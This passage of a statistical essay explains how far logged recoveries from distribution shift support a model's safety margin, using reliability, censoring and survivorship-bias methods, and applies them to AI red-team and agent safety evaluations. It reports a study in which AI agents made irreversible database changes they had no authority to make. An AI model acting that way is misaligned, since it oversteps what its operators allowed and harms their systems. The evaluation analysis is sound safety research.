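# Estimating how much distribution shift a model tolerates from its past recoveries

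## What does it mean to infer tolerance from recoveries?

Developers train a machine-learning model on data gathered under one set of conditions, and people then use it under others. This difference, called distribution shift, often makes the model perform worse. Some models later return to acceptable performance, with or without retraining. An operator who has seen many such recoveries may treat them as evidence of a safety margin. The size of the margin they support, and what they imply about shifts stronger than any the model has recovered from, depend on what the operator recorded and which quantity the operator is trying to estimate.

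Suppose the operator of a deployed model has logged 300 recoveries and graded the severity of the shift behind each one. Of these shifts, 280 had a severity below 4 and 20 had a severity of 4 or more. Three reached 5, the highest severity in the log. The operator expects conditions to get worse and wants to know whether the model will recover from a shift of severity 7.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) distinguishes changes in the inputs a model receives from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In one example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more people who are hard to classify, which would be a change in inputs. Or people with the same characteristics may have different chances of employment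 in the two states, which would be a change in the relation.

Severity, written s, is the size of a shift on a stated scale. A scale that only ranks shifts is enough to show that a shift of severity 7 is worse than one of severity 5. Expressing a margin as a distance also requires equal intervals, so that going from 5 to 7 is the same increase in severity as going from 3 to 5.

An exposure is any occasion when the model is subjected to a shift, whatever the outcome. A recovery is an exposure after which the model returns to acceptable behaviour within a stated time. Someone has to choose both the standard for acceptable behaviour and the time limit. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, likewise leaves the definition of failure to the reliability engineer and the customer. For the same model and shifts, an operator who allows a week for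 recovery will log more recoveries than one who allows an hour.

The model's tolerance, T, is the severity at which it would stop recovering. This definition assumes that a model which recovers at one severity would also have recovered from anything milder on that occasion. Tolerance may vary between occasions, because two shifts of severity 5 can expose different weaknesses and developers may have updated the model in between. An estimate should therefore describe a recovery curve, R(s) = P(T > s), which gives the probability of recovery at severity s. Where T varies, a single number for tolerance is ambiguous unless it refers to a stated point on the curve, such as the severity at which the model still recovers 99 times in 100. The safety margin is the tolerance minus the severity expected in use. If the operator expects severity 7 and T is 9, the margin is 2; if T is 6, the margin is −1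 and the model fails at the expected severity.

### Load and capacity

Engineers have a ready-made picture for this problem. A component has a strength, its surroundings put stress on it, and it fails at the instant the stress exceeds the strength. *Estimation of Stress-Strength model in the Generalized Linear Failure Rate Distribution* (2013) lists medicine, psychology and quality control among the fields that use this model. Here severity plays the part of stress and tolerance the part of strength. With S for the severity of a future shift, the risk on one exposure is P(S > T). If S and T are independent, and f(s) is the probability density of severities, then

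P(S > T) = ∫ (1 − R(s)) f(s) ds.

The model's overall failure rate is the sum, across severities, of how often each one occurs times how often the model fails at it. Flood engineers plot the failure probability, 1 − R(s), against the load and call the result a fragility curve. *Performance and reliability of flood and coastal defences*, a British government report, uses these curves for dikes and sea walls.

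The word "margin" has two meanings in this literature. *Risk Informed Safety Margins Characterization (RISMC) Pathway Technical Program Plan* (Smith, Rabiti and Martineau, 2012), a plan for research on ageing nuclear plants, distinguishes a deterministic margin from a probabilistic one. The deterministic margin is a difference or a ratio, such as that between the pressure at which a tank bursts in testing and its rated pressure. The probabilistic margin is the probability that load exceeds capacity. This probability can be substantial even when the ratio is large. *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) gives a formula for it when strength and stress both follow exponential distributions. If average tolerance (strength) is nine times average severity (stress), the formula gives a failure on one exposure in ten, because both quantities vary widely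 around their averages.

The tank calculation starts from a known bursting pressure, but the operator's log of recoveries contains no such number. It contains 300 values of S, 1% of which reached severity 5. These values can help estimate how often severity 7 might occur, using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values of a sample. But they give no information about T. The operator's question about surviving severity 7 concerns R(7), and a forecast that such shifts are rare does not change R(7).

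The log gives only lower bounds on T. Twenty entries each show that tolerance was above 4 at the time, three show that it was above 5, and none shows that it was above 7. A model whose tolerance is always 5.1 and one whose tolerance is always 50 would produce the same log if they faced these 300 shifts.

How close the model came to failing on each occasion is another separate quantity, the difference T − s. *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization* (Hess, Dinh and colleagues, 2009) defines a safety margin as the minimum distance between a system's loading and its capacity. For the past record, that is the smallest T − s among the 300 exposures. We can't tell from the log which exposure that was, and it need not have been one of the three at severity 5, because tolerance could have been unusually low on a day when the shift was only a 3.

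Bridge engineers reason from survival in much the same way. Stewart and Val observe in *Role of load history in reliability-based decision analysis of aging bridges* that a bridge still standing after years of service has a resistance above any load it has carried. The argument works best for an object with one lasting strength. If the model's tolerance were fixed, the log would establish only that T > 5, and the 297 milder recoveries would add nothing. If tolerance varies from one occasion to the next, each recovery is a separate draw, and the log contains a good deal of evidence about mild shifts, three draws at severity 5, and none at severity 7. An operator has to decide which description fits before interpreting the total of 300 recoveries.

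### Three kinds of record

The 300 lines may not be a full account of what happened, although we have treated them as one so far. Three kinds of record are easy to confuse, and they support different conclusions.

| Record | What the operator holds | What it shows about tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with failures | Every exposure and its outcome | T > s after each recovery, T ≤ s after each failure |
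| Complete, without failures | Every exposure, all of them recoveries | T > s every time |
| Recoveries only | The recoveries; failures went missing | T > s in the logged cases, nothing about the others |

A complete record that includes failures gives both upper and lower bounds on tolerance. If the model had met nine shifts of severity 5 and recovered from three, the operator could estimate R(5) at roughly a third and would have little reason to expect a high recovery rate at severity 7.

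In a complete record without failures, every value of T is right-censored, meaning that the operator knows only that it exceeds some number. The term comes from life testing. NIST describes a test that runs a batch of units for a fixed number of hours. For each unit still working at the end, the tester knows only that it would fail at some later time. If severity replaces hours, a recovery at severity 5 is a censored observation of T. The operator still knows how many exposures ended in recovery, such as three out of three at severity 5, and statisticians can use such counts to calculate confidence bounds on R(s). However, NIST calls it a paradox of the field that the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability.

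Truncation removes cases altogether. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook for actuaries, gives the example of a person who joins a medical study some time after it began. If that person had died before joining, the study would have no record of them. A log is truncated in the same way if the software writes an entry only once the model has recovered, or if staff delete the files of a model they withdrew after a failure. Three recorded recoveries at severity 5 could then have come from three cases or from thirty. Treating the remaining records as complete is survivorship bias, and it can make a fragile model look robust.

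The operator cannot tell from the 300 lines alone whether they are a complete record without failures or a list of recoveries only, and has to find out how the entries came to be written.

### Single exposures and tests to failure

A single failure puts only an upper limit on the model's tolerance, T. If the model meets a shift of severity 5 and fails, the operator learns that T was 5 or less on that occasion, but not whether it was 4.9 or 1.

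Statisticians call observations of this sort current status data. Kim, Fay and Proschan (2018), in *Valid and Approximately Valid Confidence Intervals for Current Status Data*, describe a lung cancer study in which researchers must kill a mouse to see whether it has a tumour, so they learn whether a tumour had appeared by that date but not when it appeared. Kim, Fay and Proschan also note that dose can take the place of time, as when each animal gets one dose and researchers record whether it lives. *Efficient Inference for Time-to-Event Outcomes by Integrating Right-Censored and Current Status Data* (2025) contrasts this with the usual right-censored format, in which the observer sees the smaller of T and the censoring point, and so learns T exactly whenever it falls below that point. With current status data, the observer sees only the inspection point and whether T exceeds it. A log of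 separate shifts is current status data, but as long as it contains no failures the distinction makes no practical difference, since every entry amounts to T > s in either format.

Kim and colleagues also assume that the time of inspection is independent of the event, and they point out that a researcher who chose when to kill a mouse partly by how healthy it looked would break this assumption. Operators can easily break it too. If they take the model offline whenever it seems unsteady, it will encounter severity 5 only when it is running well, and three recoveries there will overstate what it can tolerate on average.

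Observing T itself requires raising the severity until the model fails. *Time-dependent reliability assessment of existing concrete bridges with varying knowledge levels* (de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues, 2023) describes the corresponding choice between two bridge tests. In a proof load test, engineers apply a chosen heavy load to show that the bridge can carry its traffic. In a collapse test, they increase the load until the bridge gives way, which measures its capacity, as Dutch engineers did with a hydraulic jack on the Vechtbrug in October 2016. The paper remarks that every truck crossing a bridge can count as a proof test, so ordinary traffic resembles a long series of small ones. Each of the operator's 300 recoveries is likewise a small proof test of the model.

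Timber researchers have combined the two approaches. *Multimodel Bayesian Analysis of Load Duration Effects in Lumber Reliability* (2021) reanalyses an experiment in which researchers held western hemlock boards under constant load for three months to four years, then broke the survivors under a steadily rising load. Before that last step, they had only a lower bound on each surviving board's strength.

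The operator could try something similar on a copy of the model, exposing it to stronger and stronger shifts until it no longer recovers, while keeping the original intact. The result would still depend on how the test was run. *Bayesian analysis of accumulated damage models in lumber reliability* (2017) defines a board's short-term strength at one rate of loading, since wood also responds to how long it bears a load. Similarly, a model brought to severity 7 in small steps may adapt or degrade along the way, and so have a different tolerance from one exposed to it all at once.

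Without a test to failure, the highest severity a model has survived is a poor stand-in for its tolerance, because that figure depends on how the model was tested. Explosives testing has the same problem. Several United Nations test procedures lower the impact or friction on a sample step by step until a set number of trials in a row produce no explosion, and then report a "limiting stimulus". Christensen and Novik (2026), in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, object that this limit is not a fixed property of the material. The required number of trials in a row without an explosion is 3 in one procedure, 6 in the two recommended ones and 25 in two others. At a load that sets off the material one time in ten, the chance of no explosion is 73% over 3 trials, 53% over 6 and 7% over 25, so the same substance will tend to get different limits from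 different procedures. Christensen and Novik prefer to estimate the stimulus that causes an explosion with a stated probability, which does not depend on the test design. The 5 in the operator's log is even more arbitrary than a limiting stimulus, because nobody designed the test, and the log might have stopped at 3 if the same model had spent those months in a calmer setting.

### Where the methods come from

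No single literature deals with inferring a model's tolerance from its recoveries. The closest precedent is in structural engineering. *Reliability of Service-Proven Structures* (1988) treats a structure's successful past as evidence of its strength and combines that evidence statistically with an earlier estimate. *Reassessing Reliability Based on Survived Loads* (2011) does the same for flood defences and describes survived loads as information that is often available but "hardly used". Survival analysis provides methods for handling censored and truncated records. Extreme value theory deals with the severity of future shifts, though Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, warn that any statistical guarantee for a region without data needs additional assumptions. The theory of tipping points, which covers systems that change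 state abruptly, offers possible signs of how near a system is to failure, such as how quickly it recovers from small disturbances.

Machine learning has a near relative of tolerance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest shift that pushes its average cost past a permitted threshold y. They measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If P is the original distribution and Q a shifted one,

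stability = the smallest D(Q‖P) for which the average cost under Q is at least y.

If a cost follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, a shift of about 0.31 can double the average cost, and a shift of about 1.61 can quadruple it. The analyst can estimate the shift needed to raise the average cost to a threshold y from costs observed under the original conditions, before any shift happens. This becomes harder as y rises because the estimate depends more on rare cases with very high costs, and Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this difficulty.

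Stability differs from tolerance in two ways that matter to the operator. It measures how far performance falls, not whether it recovers, and it assumes the shift takes the most damaging direction, whereas the 300 logged shifts went in whatever directions happened to occur. The measure is also uninformative if severity 7 turns out to involve inputs that were impossible under the original distribution, because the divergence is then infinite.

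## What does a record without failures prove?

Suppose the operator has checked how the log was recorded and found it complete, and it shows that the model recovered from all 300 shifts it encountered. Assume for now that the exposures were independent, so recovering from one shift did not change the chance of recovering from the next. The usual way of estimating a strength or a lifetime still cannot be applied, because it requires at least one failure.

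### Why there is no best estimate

Statisticians often choose between possible curves by their likelihood, which is the probability each curve gives to the data. Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, give the general form for reliability data. A unit that failed at a known point contributes the probability density at that point, and a right-censored unit contributes the probability of lasting beyond the point where observation stopped. Every entry in the operator's log is right-censored, so the likelihood is

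L = R(s₁) × R(s₂) × … × R(s₃₀₀).

No factor can exceed 1, so L is largest when R equals 1 at every severity in the log. Many curves satisfy this, because no entry depends on R beyond severity 5.

Restricting the choice to a family of smooth curves does not help by itself. Shifting the whole curve towards higher tolerances always improves the fit, so the best-fitting tolerance is infinite. One failure would change this by adding a factor of 1 − R(s), which shrinks as R approaches 1 and would balance the factors from the recoveries at some finite tolerance.

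A Bayesian analyst can get a finite answer by starting from a prior belief. If the analyst initially considers every value of R(5) between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after three recoveries at severity 5, the estimated chance of a fourth is 4 in 5. With only three observations, though, that estimate depends heavily on the prior belief.

### A lower bound at each severity

The log can rule out low values of R. Pick a severity s and let n be the number of exposures at s or above. If R falls as severity rises, the model's chance of recovery on each of those occasions was at most R(s), and its chance of recovering on all of them was at most R(s)ⁿ. Now choose a small probability α, such as 0.05. If R(s) were below α^(1/n), n recoveries in a row would have had a probability below α. The operator can therefore state, at confidence 1 − α, that

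R(s) ≥ α^(1/n).

This is the success-run bound. "Confidence" here describes the method, so someone who used it repeatedly at 95% confidence would state a false bound at most one time in twenty. For the operator's log, the bound gives these figures.

| Severity | Recoveries at or above it | Lower bound on R (95%) | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mix | 300 | 0.990 | 1.0% |
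| 4 | 20 | 0.861 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.368 | 63.2% |
| Above 5 | 0 | none | 100% |

The figure for the whole mix bounds the average recovery rate over the 300 logged severities, most of which are mild. The figure for severity 5 is a lower bound rather than an estimate. A model that recovers half the time at severity 5 would recover three times in a row one time in eight, and a model that recovers 80% of the time would do so about half the time.

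There is no bound at severity 7. Assuming that R falls with severity lets us count a recovery at severity 5 as evidence about severity 4, but not about higher severities.

The operator can assert all of these bounds together at 95% confidence. If any of them were false, the full log of 300 recoveries would have had a probability below 5%. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for tests in which the event of interest never occurs. Their proof requires the tester to fix the number of trials in advance. An operator who stopped logging at the first sign of trouble, or who chose this model from several because its log showed no failures, could not use the bound.

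Manufacturers run this calculation in reverse to find how many tests they need. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) states that 29 tests without a fracture demonstrate 90% reliability at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, the operator would need 26 more recoveries at severity 5, with no failures, to claim that R(5) is at least 0.9, or 296 more to claim 0.99. Even a part with a true reliability of 0.99 gets through all 29 tests only 74.7% of the time. A plan with 46 tests that permits one fracture demonstrates the same 90% reliability, and the same part passes it 92.2% of the time. The paper also recommends reporting fractures at strains above the demonstration level, to find out when and where parts break.

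A clean record at one severity can be a poor guide to the next, as an experiment on simulated robots shows. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested controllers trained by trial and error, running 10,000 episodes at each of several noise levels and restarting the simulator from a fresh random state each time to keep the episodes independent. One controller, which steered a simulated car, never failed its task in 10,000 episodes without noise, although it broke safety limits in about a fifth of them. The upper bound on its task failure rate was 0.0004, at 90% confidence and after correcting for the many noise settings tested. With noise of intensity 0.05 in its sensor readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, it failed the task in 70% of episodes.

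### The rule of three

Medical researchers often approximate the 95% bound, the highest failure rate not ruled out, as 3/n. This works when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 recoveries, this gives 1%, which matches the exact figure. For 20 it gives 15% instead of 13.9%, and for 3 it gives 100% instead of 63.2%, so the approximation is best kept for samples of more than about 30.

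Drug regulators expect companies to use the rule when a side effect did not occur in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The article points out that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. This happens because 3/n is an upper limit, which is high in a small trial however safe the drug is. With only three recoveries at severity 5, the operator's upper limit on the failure rate is also high, however well the model tolerates the shift.

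*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a study reports no events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how many patients they followed for how long. The operator's count of 300 covers only the numbers, not how thoroughly staff checked for recovery. If they only glanced at a dashboard, some of the 300 may have been failures that nobody noticed, and then none of the bounds in the table would hold.

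### What an assumed shape adds

A bound above severity 5 requires an assumption about how R falls. Reliability engineers often use the Weibull distribution, which in terms of severity is

R(s) = exp(−(s/η)^β).

The scale η is the severity at which the recovery rate has dropped to about 37%. The shape β controls how abruptly the rate drops. If β is large, tolerance hardly varies between occasions, and R stays near 1 before falling steeply.

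A log without failures cannot determine both numbers. But if the engineer supplies β, the log gives a lower bound on η:

η ≥ (Σ sᵢ^β / ln(1/α))^(1/β).

In 1985, General Electric statistician Wayne Nelson recommended this approach for data with few or no failures when similar data provide a value of β. ReliaWiki's *1P-Weibull with Zero Failure Data* gives an example that uses time instead of severity. None of 64 units had failed, and the longest-running had reached a time of 4,000. With β set to 2, the 95% lower bound on η is 10,250, more than two and a half times the longest run.

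The same result can be written as a success-run bound, which makes the role of β easier to see:

R(s) ≥ α^(1/m), where m = Σ (sᵢ/s)^β.

Each recovery from a shift milder than s counts as a fraction of a recovery at s, and β determines the fraction. For s = 7, we treat the 17 shifts between 4 and 5 as severity 4 and leave out the 280 below 4.

| Assumed β | Worth of one recovery at severity 5 | Equivalent recoveries at 7 (m) | Lower bound on R(7) (95%) |
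|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 11.9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 7.1 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.0005 |

The operator can get almost any answer about severity 7 from the same log by changing β, which the log does not contain. If the analysis included the 280 mild shifts and they all had severity 2, the bound for β = 2 would rise from 0.66 to 0.90, while the bound for β = 8 would stay below 0.001. An analyst who picks a low β assumes that recoveries from mild shifts are good evidence about severe ones.

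Engineers sometimes have a sound basis for choosing β. Tian and colleagues note that wear makes the failure rate rise with time, which implies a β above 1, and that experience with the same failure mechanism in the same material can narrow it further. An operator has nothing comparable unless similar models have failed under similar shifts. JMP's *Weibayes Report* (2026), a documentation page for a statistics package, describes how the program handles data without failures. The program starts with an exponential model, which is a Weibull with β = 1, and the user then types in another value, which can be a guess. With severity in place of time, the row for β = 1 is the most generous in the table.

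A few failures may not be enough to estimate the Weibull shape parameter, β. Tian and colleagues describe 1,940 US Navy missiles launched up to 18 years after manufacture. The rocket motors worked in 1,937 of them and failed catastrophically in the other three. The Navy wanted to know what fraction of motors would fail by 20 years. When both Weibull parameters were estimated from the data, the confidence interval for that fraction ran from 0.023 to 0.9999. The best estimate of β was 8.1, which is surprisingly high because most failure mechanisms in the field have a β below 4.

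### A clean record against a single failure

Safety tests of language models often produce records like the operator's. In a common kind of test, evaluators send a model a fixed set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and count the harmful answers it gives. Each prompt is a trial, and a harmless answer corresponds to a recovery. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the success-run bound to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. If none produces a harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still give no harmful answers 59% of the time.

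Kaur then asks how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. The probability of the result under the higher rate, divided by its probability under the lower one, is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate. A factor near 1 means that the result is hardly evidence at all. For 520 prompts, Kaur's figures convert to these factors:

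| Higher rate p | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean record moves the odds further than a record with one harmful answer when p is above about 0.133%, and less far when p is below that. Kaur concludes that a clean record is the stronger evidence when harm is common, which is correct but easy to misread. When p is 1%, both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the higher rate would have produced about five harmful answers. A single harmful answer counts against the model only when p is below about 0.267%. A clean record therefore outweighs an opposing failure only in the narrow range between about 0.133% and 0.267%.

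A clean record is nearly useless as evidence about rare harms, and a larger test helps only up to a point. Kaur calculates that even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher of two possible failure rates if that higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

By the same calculation, the operator's three recoveries at severity 5 multiply the odds of a 50% failure rate relative to a 25% rate by 0.30, but the odds of a 10% rate relative to a 5% rate by only 0.85. The log is therefore fair evidence against a high failure rate at severity 5, but weak evidence that the model is reliable there.

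A record of recoveries also cannot show that a model is incapable of failing. Kaur points out that a single harmful answer, if testers can reproduce it, shows that a model is capable of giving it, but no number of harmless answers shows that it is incapable.

### Why discrimination matters more than size

A trial is more informative the more differently a safe model and an unsafe one would respond to it. Kaur measures this in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds that a model is safe. Suppose a skilled tester's campaign draws harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A campaign that finds no harm then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. Now suppose each prompt in a fixed set draws harm from an unsafe model 0.1% of the time and from a safe one 0.05% of the time. It would take about 4,400 of these prompts without a failure to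 provide the same evidence, and 520 would provide 0.38 bits.

For a null result to be strong evidence of safety, a campaign must succeed often against unsafe models and much less often against safe ones. If it also succeeded against safe models 85% of the time, five campaigns without a finding would together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one of the more discriminating campaigns. If the two rates were equal, a null result would provide no evidence.

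These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. Testers can find how often a procedure exposes an unsafe model only if they have a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes this rate. The number of trials is also easy to inflate. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one campaign and should count it as one trial.

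Most of the operator's log hardly helps to tell whether the model is fragile or robust, because either kind would probably have recovered from the 280 shifts below severity 4. One shift of severity 7, from which only a robust model would recover, could be more informative than all 280, which is why tests designed to find failures are useful.

### Unrepresentative and dependent exposures

Kaur's bounds apply only to the kind of input the test used. A model can pass the test and fail in use if it is harmful on prompts that users send constantly but the test almost never includes, and no number of clean trials rules this out. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison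 does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers.

The operator's bound of 0.990 likewise applies only to a future with the same mix of shifts as the log, but the operator expects conditions to get worse. If half of next year's shifts had severity 7, the model could fail at least half the time without contradicting the log.

The outcomes must also be independent. Shifts tend to arrive in groups with a common cause, such as a change of supplier or a bad winter, and a model that recovers from one shift in a group is likely to recover from the others. The standard correction replaces n with the effective sample size, n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where m is now the average group size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The divisor is called the design effect.

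Researchers have measured ρ for some AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software, repeating each task at least eight times, then checked the databases for irreversible changes the agent had no authority to make. The correlation between repeated runs of the same model on the same task was 0.212 for the models tested after the method was developed. Khurdi also cites a value of 0.48 from an earlier benchmark, but that figure is for scores on a continuous scale, not for whether damage occurred.

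Suppose the operator's 300 shifts came in 30 groups of ten.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of exposures | Lower bound on the average recovery rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 0.981 |
| 0.212 | 103 | 0.971 |
| 0.48 | 56 | 0.948 |

These bounds are approximate. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula and prefers a model that includes the correlation directly. Khurdi's values do not come from recoveries after a shift, so they only suggest how large the correction could be. The effect is more serious where data are scarce. If the three shifts of severity 5 were really one event that the software logged three times, n is 1 and the lower bound on R(5) falls from 0.368 to 0.05. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who suspects positive correlation may even lose confidence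 in a failure bound as runs without failures accumulate.

Repeated trials under the same conditions are also worth running when the correlation is below 1. No model in Khurdi's study did damage on every run of any task. Among 13 pairings of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run would have missed the problem 80% of the time on average. In a confirmatory set of five pairings, the figure was 57.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, it would take 18 independent runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

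### From one exposure to many

The bounds so far apply to a single future shift, but the operator cares about a whole period of use. If the next N shifts are independent draws from the same mix as the n shifts in the log, the chance of recovering from all of them is at least α^(N/n), with confidence 1 − α. With n = 300, the 95% lower bound is 0.74 for the next 30 shifts and 0.05 for the next 300. The bound is at least 0.95 only when N is five or fewer.

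The calculation also depends on what carries over from one attempt to the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study this in tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. Testers divide the task into milestones, place the agent at the start of each one and see whether it gets through. In these tests, the reassuring result is that the agent never succeeds. They reanalyse a 2024 test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each attempted a four-milestone task and failed all ten runs at every milestone, a total of forty failed runs per model.

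The paper then gives a limit, at 97.5% confidence, on how many attempts an agent can make in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit from the forty zeros is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10.

Forty zeros are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone. An agent that loses all progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00006 from any starting point. There are 166 possible starting points in 169 attempts, so the total probability is just under 1%. The result is different for an agent that keeps its progress because it needs four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the number of ways to place them grows much faster.

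The operator similarly needs to know whether a recovered model is fully restored. If harm from one shift remains when the next arrives, shifts that the model could survive separately might together make it fail. A list of 300 recoveries does not show that the model was fully restored each time unless someone also checked its state after each one.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that at every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success is no higher than in the test. They call this the transport assumption. The test does not check it, and a shared hidden cause would violate it. Suppose a hidden condition that occurs 5% of the time makes every attempt succeed, and every attempt fails without it. Tests of separate milestones would each show a 5% success rate, and multiplying these rates would put the chance of passing two milestones at 0.25%, when the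 true chance would be 5%.

### Zeros without denominators

All of these bounds require n, which published safety results do not always give. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for reports of zero or near-zero results from eight AI developers and selected one claim from each where possible. OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 runs of one task, Anthropic 0 of 4 tasks solved, and Google DeepMind 0 of 13 challenges solved. The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator, and Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral.

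If the trials in those three counts were independent and representative, the 95% upper bounds on the success rates would be 26%, 53% and 21%. Singh warns against treating the trials this way because their units differ. Anthropic's four are tasks with up to 30 tries each, while OpenAI's ten are repeated runs of a single task. The audit also covers only one claim per developer, so it does not show how common missing denominators are, or that a developer omits them elsewhere.

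Even a report with a denominator can leave the relevant rate unknown. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. Readers can therefore calculate the harm rate per prompt but not per response, the rate that matters to a user who receives one answer.

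Singh's audit includes Microsoft's claim of a "0%" defect rate for self-harm content. Without a count or a rounding rule, a reader cannot tell whether that means no defects in twenty trials or a few in ten thousand. The operator could likewise truthfully report a 100% recovery rate at severity 5, but a reader would need to know that it came from three exposures to see that the true rate could be as low as 37%.

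## What if failures never entered the record?

Suppose the operator reads the logging code and finds that it writes an entry only after the model recovers. The bounds from the last section then no longer hold, because the log would contain no failures even if the model recovered from only one shift in a hundred.

The log has only 17 recoveries between severity 4 and 5, and three at severity 5. Severe shifts may have been rare, or they may have been common and the model seldom recovered from them. If there were 34 shifts between severity 4 and 5 and 30 at severity 5, the model's recovery rates were 50% and 10%, and at least 44 failures are missing from the log. An operator who took the log as complete would conclude that R(5) is at least 0.368, which is more than three times the true rate.

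### One record, two explanations

As before, f(s) is the density of severities among all exposures. At each severity, only a fraction R(s) of exposures reach the log, so the recorded severities have density

g(s) = f(s)R(s) / p, where p = ∫ f(s)R(s) ds.

The number p is the overall recovery rate, which is also the fraction of exposures that reach the log. A longer log gives a better estimate of g, but g depends on f and R only through their product. For almost any proposed recovery curve R, the operator can find an f that fits the log by dividing g by R and rescaling the result so that it integrates to 1. This means f and R are not identifiable, because no amount of such data can separate them.

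An example with exponential distributions shows how far apart the explanations can be. Suppose that f(s) = e^(−s), an exponential distribution with rate 1 and an average severity of 1, and that R(s) = e^(−s). Their product, e^(−2s), integrates to p = 1/2, so half of all exposures fail. The recorded severities have density 2e^(−2s), an exponential distribution with rate 2.

Now suppose f(s) = 2e^(−2s) and R(s) = 1 at every severity. The product is again 2e^(−2s), but p is 1. The recorded severities have the same distribution as before, and no exposure fails.

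| For 300 logged recoveries | f has rate 1, R(s) = e^(−s) | f has rate 2, R(s) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected exposures | 600 | 300 |
| Expected failures | 300 | 0 |
| Expected exposures above severity 2 | 81 | 5.5 |
| Expected recoveries above severity 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| R(2) | 0.135 | 1 |

These two cases belong to a larger family. If f is exponential with any rate a between 0 and 2, and R(s) = e^(−(2−a)s), the record is the same, but the fraction of exposures that fail is 1 − a/2. When a = 0.1, 95% of exposures fail.

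An analyst can still get an estimate of η by assuming shapes for both curves. If f is exponential and R is a Weibull curve with β = 2, any bend in the logarithm of g must come from R, and the analyst can estimate η from it. But a bend in f would produce the same record, so the estimate depends on the assumption that f is exponential.

### How an AI operator loses failures

Failures can be missing from a record even when no one has hidden them. Lindqvist (2005), in *Lecture Week 7 Supplement*, gives the example of electronic components that a manufacturer runs for 1,000 hours before use. Later observers see only the components that passed and do not know how many failed.

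An AI system can lose failures in a similar way if the code that writes the log runs inside the session it describes. When a shift makes the session crash, the code stops too. Moving the code elsewhere does not help if the operator judges recovery by what users do next, such as rating an answer or finishing a task. A user who gives up during a bad spell does neither, and the operator may count only those who stayed until the model worked again. (An AI agent that mistakes its own failure for a recovery causes a different problem, a false entry rather than a missing one.)

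Withdrawing a model can remove its whole history, including its recoveries. Suppose a company runs 1,000 versions of a model, each with a 0.8 chance of recovering from a shift of severity 4. The company withdraws a version and deletes its log the first time it fails. After 20 such shifts, about 12 versions remain. Each has a log of 20 recoveries in 20 shifts, so the success-run bound puts its recovery rate at 0.861 or higher, although the true rate for all 12 is 0.8.

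Losing only some of the failures also makes the record misleading. If the model recovers half the time, and the log includes every recovery but only one failure in ten, the logged recovery rate is 91%. This may be harder to notice than a total loss, because a log with a few failures looks complete.

### Wald's aircraft

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, studied such a record during the Second World War. The Center for Naval Analyses printed his memoranda in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. By then, analysts had applied his method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

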